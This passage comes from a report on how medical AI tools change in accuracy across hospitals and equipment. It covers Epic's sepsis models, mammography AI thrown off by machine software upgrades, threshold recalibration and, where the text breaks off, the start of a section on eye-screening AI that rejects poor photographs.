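In spring 2020, the mix of patients changed suddenly in many hospitals at once. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted version 1's alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

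| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row comes from a fall in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the fall to 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. It reached 21% because the number of alerts also rose, by 43%.

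The most likely cause is a shift towards sicker patients, many of whom had a new disease that can resemble bacterial sepsis. If doctors also gave more antibiotics as a precaution, that feature would have raised scores too, but the study did not examine individual features. It also did not measure accuracy, so its figures do not show whether the extra alerts were wrong.

Nurses at Michigan noticed the change without any statistics and reported that there were too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. A daily count of alerts would also have shown the change.

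### Version 2: a model tuned to each hospital

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by those before it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic started with 900 candidate variables and kept 66 features. The inputs still include medication records.

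Hospitals can run Epic's general version of the model or tune it to their own patients. Dutta and colleagues describe the tuning at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. Epic set the model's structure, features and training settings. Local staff matched each feature to its equivalent in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters.

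Tuning partly solves the problem of divided data, because the supplier sends its training procedure to the hospital and the model is trained on the hospital's own records. If local doctors order antibiotics freely, or the local laboratory's results run slightly high, the model can learn what those orders and results mean at that hospital.

Mass General Brigham left its model unchanged after training, so later changes, such as a new analyser or ordering policy, would have affected it like any other locked model. Feature matching is another weak point. If staff matched a feature wrongly in both the old records and the live feed, the trees might learn to work around the error. If the two sources differed, the hospital would have the same mismatch that contributed to the failure in Atlanta.

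Some input rules rely on assumptions about how staff keep records. When a record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the Mass General Brigham model treated the patient as breathing room air. That is usually sensible, but if a nurse forgot to record an oxygen mask, the patient would look healthier than they were.

### Four health systems, four thresholds

The largest test of version 2 is the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covers 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine suspected infection with failing organs. To compare false alarms, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

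| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

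These AUROCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for version 2. Version 1, running silently on the same encounters, reached 0.65 to 0.84.

Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommends a score threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluating the model. At Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, and the hospital would have to lower it to 14 to reach 60%. At Emory, a threshold of 25 would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms. The score is not a probability, and after tuning each hospital has a slightly different model, so a threshold that works at Emory is a poor guide for Michigan. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients.

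We don't know how much the tuning itself helped. Version 2 can be tuned, but it also differs from version 1 in its algorithm and training, and Wong and colleagues had no untuned version for comparison. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned version 2 at three hospitals near Boston and found a per-patient AUROC of 0.86. Dutta and colleagues found 0.89 for the tuned model at Mass General Brigham. The difference is small, and the two teams had different patients and methods. A fair test would run the tuned and untuned models on the same encounters.

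Version 2 appears to rely less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues also concluded that their model did not lose accuracy before doctors acted, but in their own results, AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores before the first lactate order.

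Even a warning before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis may come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians wanted to start antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Emory's median warning, 1.9 hours before the criteria were met, would come well after that.

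The live alerts could also have made version 2 look more accurate than it was in the four-system study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. But the hospitals had used version 1 alerts before, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

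### The blood count that has not arrived

A complete blood count measures red cells, white cells and platelets, and an abnormal white cell count is a common sign of infection. Version 2 gives erratic scores in the first hour of a visit if the blood count results are not yet available. Epic found the problem in its own tests and recommends disregarding those scores.

This is a missing-feature shift that lasts an hour or less for each patient. Disregarding the score is a form of refusing the input, and it's safer than showing doctors an unreliable number. But people who are very ill when they arrive may meet the criteria for sepsis before the model has a usable score.

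Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. The researchers point to differences in how quickly hospitals can draw and process blood, which depend on staffing, patient numbers and laboratory access.

The 60% sensitivity applies only to the cases left after the exclusion. At Michigan, these were 69.9% of sepsis cases, so the model caught 42% of all sepsis cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. The AUROCs also describe only the patients the model could score. Drawing blood sooner might supply the missing result, but retraining the model would not.

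### From 60% sensitivity to 13% correct alerts

At Michigan, only 13% of the patients whom version 2 flagged had sepsis. The figure follows from three others: 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, sensitivity was 0.60 and specificity was 0.83. For 10,000 encounters, the calculation is:

- Sepsis occurs in 410 encounters and does not occur in 9,590.
- The model flags 60% of the 410, which is 246 correct alerts.
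- It leaves 83% of the 9,590 unflagged and wrongly flags the other 17%, which is about 1,630.
- Of the 1,876 flagged patients, 246 have sepsis, or 13%.

In symbols, with p for the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The formula can separate a difference in patients from a difference in the model's accuracy. Oregon's positive predictive value was twice Michigan's. If Michigan kept its specificity of 0.83 but had Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, its positive predictive value would rise from 13% to 19%. Raising specificity to Oregon's 0.88 as well gives about 25%, close to the reported 26%. So roughly half of the difference between the two hospitals comes from Oregon's higher sepsis rate.

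MetroHealth, by contrast, had the best AUROC and specificity of the four, but sepsis was so rare there that only one in five flagged patients had it.

### Why scores per patient look better than scores per prediction

The figures in the table of four health systems treat each hospital visit as one case. A patient with sepsis counts as caught if any score reached the threshold beforehand. But patients usually receive many scores, with a median of 93 per patient at Michigan. Researchers can also grade each score separately by checking whether sepsis followed within a set time.

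Suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after arrival and receives a score every 15 minutes. The score is above the threshold from hour 10 to hour 12, drops, and rises above it again from hour 38 until sepsis begins. Counted per patient, this is one success. The result is different if each score is counted separately and should be high only in the four hours before sepsis. The eight high scores around hour 11 are then false alarms, and the last four hours contain eight misses followed by eight correct alerts, so sensitivity and positive predictive value are both 50% for this patient.

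In the four-system study, judging each score by whether the patient developed sepsis within the next four hours lowered AUROC to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to check 24 alerts at Emory and 69 at Michigan to find one patient who developed sepsis within those four hours. Counting sepsis at any later point in the stay reduced those numbers to 7 and 8. The longer window suits decisions such as putting a patient on a watch list, but the four-hour window is closer to the question a nurse faces when an alert appears.

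Tuttle and colleagues found a much larger gap in 31,951 hospitalisations. The untuned version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 when measured per patient and 0.62 when measured per prediction. The number of false alerts for each correct one rose from about 6 to 24.

They argue that the per-patient method favours the model. The method used the highest score from the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, ignoring earlier false alarms, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis usually had short stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was less time for a false alarm.

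The figure of 0.62 from Tuttle and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 0.75 to 0.86 in the four-system study. They calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. This compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so the fact that most sepsis appears early does not raise the model's score.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, but this can worsen the model's performance. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. In the invented case, a false alarm at hour 33 would silence the system until hour 41, an hour after sepsis began.

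### Epic's other tools

Epic also supplies other models, and not all of these have fallen short of the company's figures. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies published up to August 2025, covering over 2.3 million patients. All the sepsis studies among them concern version 1 of the sepsis model.

| Tool | What it predicts | Outside AUROC, pooled | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
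| Deterioration index | Transfer to intensive care or death | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Readmission model | Unplanned return within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life index | Death within a year | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| No-show model | Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration index's average result almost exactly matched Epic's figure. The index reads the same kind of hospital record as the sepsis model, so a general failure of Epic's software to deliver usable data is unlikely to explain the sepsis results. But individual results for the index ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients, to 0.85 at one Yale New Haven hospital.

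A clear outcome may not be enough to explain the index's success. A transfer or a death is much easier to define than sepsis, but death within a year is just as clear, and the end-of-life index still fell 0.13 short. Two of its three studies included only cancer patients and obtained 0.71 and 0.73. The third, of people aged 65 or older in the community, reached 0.82. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from testing the tool on a narrower group, in which patients are harder to tell apart.

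The pooled sepsis figure counts many hospital stays twice because two of the three studies behind it cover the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods. This hardly affects the average, since their results were 0.62 and 0.63, but the evidence comes from fewer places than a reader might expect from the total of 922,754 patients.

### How much of the variation comes from the inputs

The best evidence on what else can change these numbers comes from Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians. They graded the same scores, from 198,494 encounters, against three definitions of sepsis.

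| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients, inputs and model were identical, but AUROC varied by 0.09, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. Anyone who compares 0.85 from one paper with 0.94 from another could mistake a difference in definition for a fault in the data.

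Wong and colleagues avoided this by using Sepsis-3 in all four systems, so the spread in their results needs another explanation, and patient mix is a strong candidate. When Dutta and colleagues measured how well scores predicted sepsis within eight hours, AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. In the four-system study, 72% of Emory's sepsis cases and 60% of MetroHealth's began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Emory and MetroHealth, which had more of these easier cases, also had the higher AUROCs.

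Ordering habits further complicate the comparison. Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, requires orders for a culture and antibiotics. A hospital where doctors order both more readily will send the model different inputs and also record more sepsis cases. If AUROC then changes, it is hard to tell whether the model's scores or the recorded cases changed more.

Only two findings point to particular inputs. The missing blood count is the clearer one, because the feature, the hour and the affected patients are all known. The other, from Kamran and colleagues' comparison model, is a rougher estimate of how much version 1 depended on doctors' orders at one hospital. Neither explains why version 2 ranks patients better at MetroHealth than at Michigan.

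To answer that, researchers would need to compare how often each feature was missing at each hospital, how late it arrived, and whether the same blood sample or nursing assessment would have produced the same entry. None of the multi-hospital results on version 2 includes such a comparison. The four health systems in the largest study combined only their results and did not share patient data.

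## Breast-screening AI and the mammography machine

Each score from the sepsis model uses dozens of entries made by different staff, so researchers could trace little of its uneven accuracy to particular inputs. A product that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, usually uses four images from a single machine for each woman, and each image file records which software produced it. If the product suddenly flags far more women, investigators can check whether the machine changed on the same date.

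A screening programme recalls a woman when her images look suspicious, which means it invites her back for further tests. In the UK, two trained readers judge each set of images, and a third reader or a panel usually arbitrates when they disagree. Suppliers offer AI products mainly to replace one of the two readers or to check their work. A product's recall rate is the share of women it would recall if it decided alone.

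### From X-ray to image file

The machine presses the breast flat with a paddle and sends X-rays through it to a detector. An automatic control sets the dose, and a lower dose gives a noisier image. Many machines also have a grid that blocks X-rays scattered by the tissue, which would otherwise reduce contrast.

The detector produces a raw image, labelled "for processing". The manufacturer's software then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye, and saves the result as a "for presentation" image. This processing can also make some of the original information less visible. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI suppliers mostly design their products for the processed version because hospitals rarely keep the raw one.

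The AI product's input is therefore partly the output of another company's software. In the notation X = m_E(L), L is the breast, and m_E covers the paddle, dose, grid, detector and processing. An update meant to make images clearer for radiologists can suddenly change m_E. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that AI suppliers have little control over such updates. A supplier may not know that one has taken place.

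### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The first clear case comes from the NHS screening service in Grampian, the region around Aberdeen in Scotland. A team there tested Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored images from 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. The women had already received their results, so the test did not affect their care. All five of the service's machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from machines made by Hologic and three other manufacturers, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

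Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1. At the supplier's threshold of 0.1117, it flagged 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but the threshold was unusable. Kheiron used part of the local data to set a new threshold of 0.2938.

When the team plotted the results by month, they found a second problem. On four of the machines, Mia's recall rate jumped and stayed high, starting on a different date for each machine. Mia had not changed, but the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software and roughly three times as high, between 23.8% and 38.6%, on the new software.

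The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. Human readers gave no warning of the problem, as the first reader's monthly recall rate was between 3.8% and 6.9% before the upgrades and between 2.5% and 7.9% after them.

The upgrade's effect on the images is less certain. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a hardly visible change in sharpness and report that recalls rose about fourfold. They identify the new software as version 1.10.0.412, whereas the Grampian team recorded a change from version 1.7 to 1.8. The changes listed for 1.10.0.412 include a higher dose for small breasts and new processing of the breast edge, so if that version was installed, sharpness may not have been the only thing that changed.

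### What recalibration restored

To fix this, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. A woman with a score of 0.35 would be recalled if her machine ran the old software but not if it ran the new. The next table gives the results for 45,444 women whose data Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds. The 303 cancers in it are those that routine screening found.

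| | Mia, supplier's threshold | Mia, separate thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged | 298 of 303 | 277 of 303 | 261 of 303 |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

Recalibration removed about 16,000 of Mia's 21,929 flags, but Mia then missed 21 cancers that the original threshold would have caught. It still flagged 16 more cancers than the first reader, although a difference that small could be due to chance, and it flagged 3,450 more women. Some of those flags were useful, because Mia picked out 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds.

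For the recalibration, Kheiron received 16,204 screening examinations, including 200 with confirmed cancer. So few cancer cases were imaged on machines running the new software that the team had to supply 35 more cases.

The same service later used Mia on current patients. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), de Vries, Lip and colleagues report that they paused all hardware and software changes to the machines during the study, which ran from February to October 2023. Kheiron recommended recalibrating again before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the older images.

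Mia was still useful. When it flagged a woman whom the human readers had not recalled, senior readers looked at her images again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. However, a freeze on upgrades, though practical for a study of a few months, is not practical for a machine's whole working life.

The study also had a much simpler input failure. An error in old code ended some sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women (29%) never reached Mia. Human readers found cancer at nearly the same rate in affected and unaffected women, so the fault probably did not bias the results. In a service that relied on Mia as its second reader, those women would have needed another person to read their images.

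### Google's system and an eight-year gap

Google's system had trouble with the same Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on stored images from 115,973 women at five UK services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. Performance was broadly the same on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But the system flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia.

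The rate for the two models together is 6.6%, so a comparison by manufacturer would have hidden the problem. The two models were used to screen different women, possibly at different services, so the machine may not explain the whole gap.

The system then ran in a silent trial at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. It scored new images, but nobody acted on the scores. The team had used historical data, mainly from 2016, to set a threshold for each of the two services. After about two weeks, they reviewed the recall rates and raised the thresholds.

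| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Google's system, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the system's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met this target, but at service 2 the system's rate was still more than 5 points above the reader's. The team had to rely on recall rates because most women's outcomes were not yet known.

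AUROC was 0.98 for each breast in both the historical data and the trial. As in Aberdeen, the AI still ranked cases well, but its threshold no longer worked. The trial figure is based on 73 cancers, all found by the human readers during that screening round. A cancer that both readers missed would count as a healthy case, so the true AUROC may be lower.

Kelly and colleagues list newer machines as one of several sources of the shift. Cancer was more common in the second part of the trial than in the first. The readers' specificity had also risen since 2016, especially at service 2, which lowered the recall rate the system had to match. An 8-week trial cannot separate these causes, particularly because recall rates varied considerably from week to week.

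### Three machines in Switzerland

The products in Aberdeen and London flagged too many women, but a product in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen flagged too few on one type of machine, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 stored mammograms from three models of machine.

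The researchers first chose one threshold for all three machines, then a separate one for each. In both cases they chose thresholds to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged | 67 of 74 (90.5%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 23 of 35 (65.7%) |
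| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at the separate threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers flagged | 65 of 74 (87.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) |

Thousands of images provide strong evidence that scores differ between machines. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, scores averaged 6.4 on the Philips machine, 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on GE. Cancers found by screening had a median score of 28 on Philips and 75 on Siemens. A radiologist who reads images from all three machines could easily be misled, because a score of 28 should cause more concern on a Philips image than on a Siemens one.

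The evidence on missed cancers is much weaker. The improvement on Philips machines from 65.7% to 77.1% means four more cancers detected out of 35. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure (60% to 90%) overlaps with the one for Siemens. The researchers also chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms, because they had too few cancers to split the data. This tends to make the separate thresholds look better than they would on mammograms from other women.

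Blum and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the Philips machine remained poor even with its own threshold, and that the product may be unsuitable for some machines. They suspect iCAD trained the product on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details.

Radiologists had found eight of the cancers that the product missed at the separate threshold, so the Philips images did contain useful information. But low sensitivity alone does not prove that the product ranks Philips images badly, because the Philips threshold was stricter in practice. It flagged 8.4% of women, compared with 12.9% on Siemens, and specificity was higher, at 92.0% compared with 87.6%. A lower threshold might have caught more cancers, with more false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity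 was 84.6% on Philips and 87.7% on Siemens, but 35 cancers are too few to confirm that difference.

### Recalibrating without known outcomes

Setting a threshold for each machine in the usual way requires cancers with confirmed diagnoses, which accumulate slowly. Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked at Kheiron, propose a method that uses only the scores. It has three steps:

1. Collect scores from a reference machine, for which the threshold is known to work, and from the new machine.
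2. Match the two sets by rank. If 90% of scores fall below 0.30 on the reference machine and 90% fall below 0.45 on the new one, then 0.45 on the new machine corresponds to 0.30.
3. Convert every later score from the new machine in this way, and keep the original threshold.

With a threshold of 0.30, the AI now flags 10% of women on both machines. The researchers tested the method on a simple research model, whose threshold they had set so that sensitivity equalled specificity on Hologic images. On images from the Italian manufacturer IMS Giotto, the method raised Youden's index from 0.30 to 0.65. On Siemens and GE images, it hardly changed the index but largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

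The method worked with images from as few as 250 women on the new machine. The team also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. This shifted the balance immediately, and the method corrected it quickly using scores from the previous two weeks. Because the method treats each machine separately, upgrading one does not affect the scores from the others.

The method assumes that cancer is about equally common among the women screened on each machine. Suppose a mobile unit visits a district where many women are overdue for screening and cancer is twice as common as usual. The product should flag more women there, but the conversion would push the share flagged back towards 10% and hide a real difference. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore also recommend monitoring the patient population, and suggest delaying the correction by a few days so that staff can look for other causes first.

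Like any recalibration, the conversion cannot repair a damaged ranking. It would therefore not solve the problem in St. Gallen if the product does confuse cancers with healthy tissue on Philips images. Kelly and colleagues expect that changing the threshold can compensate for moderate drift, but that a substantial change in how machines acquire images may require retraining.

### Evidence of consistent results

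The largest of these tests, also of Mia, suggests the opposite. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of version 2.0 on 275,900 screening examinations from 2009 to 2019, simulating a service in which Mia replaced the second human reader. With machines from all four manufacturers, the simulated service was at least as good as two human readers on every measure, within a margin of 10%. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, but an outside research company carried out the main analysis.

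That simulation could not have revealed the kind of failure seen in Aberdeen. When Mia disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the original arbitrator's decision, or the second reader's if there had been no arbitration. A woman whom neither human had flagged could therefore never be recalled, even if Mia flagged her. Extra flags from Mia would appear as extra arbitration, which rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%.

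Mia's accuracy on its own is a better test, and Sharma and colleagues report that too:

| Centre | Manufacturer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Hologic | 79.9% | 89.2% |
| Nottingham | GE | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| Lincolnshire | Siemens | 77.3% | 89.9% |
| Hungary | IMS Giotto | 85.7% | 96.1% |

The three English centres had very similar results. Sharma and colleagues attribute the better Hungarian results to regional differences. The Hungarian figures count interval cancers over two years rather than three, which may partly explain the higher sensitivity. Each manufacturer's images came from a single centre or group of sites, so the study cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the women or the readers.

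Mia had a specificity of 89% on Hologic images in Leeds but 53% on Hologic images in Aberdeen. The most likely explanation is that the two sites used different models of machine. The Grampian team reported that nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions before, so the Leeds images presumably came from an older model. Google's results fit this explanation, since its system also gave similar results across manufacturers but flagged more women on the Selenia Dimensions. A product that works well on several brands of machine can still fail on a new model from one of them.

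Averaging may also have hidden some changes. A software upgrade that tripled recalls for the last few months of a ten-year dataset would barely change the overall figure. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 2015 separately and found similar specificity, but a yearly average can also hide a jump. Monthly plots for each machine exposed the problem in Aberdeen.

Two other large studies are somewhat reassuring, but neither settles the question of thresholds. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) used 306,839 examinations from three UK regions and found that workflows with AI did at least as well as two human readers across groups defined by age, breast density and ethnicity. This is evidence about population shift more than measurement shift. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (2026) compared four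 algorithms, including one from iCAD, on Philips and GE images. Only one algorithm's AUROC differed significantly between the two systems. However, these algorithms estimate the risk of a future cancer from a normal mammogram rather than detect a current one, and AUROC does not measure performance at a chosen threshold.

### How much the machines vary

Aberdeen had five machines of one model. To find out how much inputs would vary across a whole country, Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK machines between January 2023 and February 2024. They read the settings from the files of test images that hospital physicists regularly take on each machine, using a phantom, a block of material with breast-like structures inside.

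| Model | Machines | Versions of the machine's software | Versions or settings of the image processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The second and third columns of figures show that you can tell little about how a machine is set up from its model name. The seven Fujifilm machines ran seven different versions of the software. One centre's Siemens machines used image processing that was named after the centre and matched no other Siemens system in the audit. The dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard, and most of the machines were above it.

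Some of these differences are visible. One Fujifilm machine imaged the same phantom twice, five months apart, at similar exposure settings. Its software and processing had changed in between, and the second image had higher contrast.

The machines' software also changes at irregular intervals. In records for 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024, between two and six software versions were in use at any one time. One version lasted ten years, and others only a year or two. A supplier therefore can't assume that training images, which may be several years old, resemble those from a hospital's current machines.

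The audit did not run any AI product on the images, so it does not show how many of these differences matter. Some updates probably don't affect the image at all. But setting a separate threshold for every configuration would be hard. The table contains 36 combinations of model and software version. The Grampian recalibration used at least 200 cancers, which would take 25,000 examinations to find at that service's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. Doing the same for all 36 combinations would take 900,000 examinations, before counting differences in dose or processing.

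It is more realistic to find out which differences change the scores and recalibrate only for those. Services could also reduce the number of combinations by setting up all their machines alike, as Mackenzie and colleagues recommend. They also see a strong case for training AI on raw images, which change less when the processing software is updated. Hospitals would then have to start storing the raw images and sending them to the product, while radiologists continued to read the processed ones.

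Any threshold can also go out of date. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, warns buyers that both a product's version and its calibration will change during a screening contract.

### When the product changes and the images do not

An update to the AI product can also change who gets flagged, even when the machines stay the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine. Because the inputs were identical, any difference in the scores must have come from the update.

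Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and 10 means a high risk of cancer.

| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 11,963 (10.2%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 false alarms by human readers | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

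The newer version was better overall. Its AUROC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and it gave the top score to 47 more of these cancers while flagging only 642 more examinations in total. But it also agreed more often with the human readers' false alarms, which could make those mistakes harder to correct.

The totals don't show how many individual women's scores changed. The number of interval cancers with the top score of 10 fell by only one, but 23 gained that score and 24 lost it. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 gained it and 11 lost it. A hospital that counted only its alerts would see a slight increase and might not realise that the product was now flagging a partly different group of women.

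A product update is easier to study than a machine upgrade. The supplier knows when the update is coming and can run both versions on a fixed set of stored images before release. After a machine upgrade, the hospital usually has only processed images, and those taken before the upgrade show different women from those taken after it. The hospital could compare the two versions of the processing software directly by running the same stored raw images through both, but most hospitals have not kept raw images.

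By 2023, the Aberdeen service had moved from Mia 2.0.1 to version 3, and its mammography machines had changed to software version 1.10. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the rise could be natural variation or could be due to a change in machine software before the study began. The new version of Mia could also have contributed. Running both versions of Mia on the 2023 images would show how much of the difference came from the product.

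## Eye-screening AI that rejects poor photographs

The mammography products scored images from a machine whether or not its software had changed. Products that screen for diabetic eye disease often guard against unfamiliar inputs by first checking the quality of each photograph and giving no result if it is too poor. This prevents some silent errors, but somebody then has to deal with the patients who have no result. In both Thailand and India, Google's system has rejected about one photograph in five.

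### Two thresholds in one product

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment usually protects sight. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retina through the pupil with a fundus camera. Graders then classify the retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (when fragile new vessels are growing). They also look for macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with oedema, or with moderate or worse retinopathy, normally need to see an eye specialist.

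An AI product grades eye photographs using a neural network trained on ones that specialists have graded. A second network can check image quality. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) describes one trained to sort photographs into gradable and ungradable.

This kind of product uses one threshold to judge the quality of a photograph and another to detect disease. If the supplier raises the quality threshold, the disease network receives clearer photographs and makes fewer mistakes, but more patients get no result. Waiting an hour does not give these patients a result, whereas a sepsis score that staff disregard at first becomes usable once the blood count arrives.

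### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes. Most nurses could tell that an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking photographs at a time to a specialist, who usually replied within one to two weeks. The process could take up to ten weeks, and Google's system was meant to give an answer in under ten minutes.

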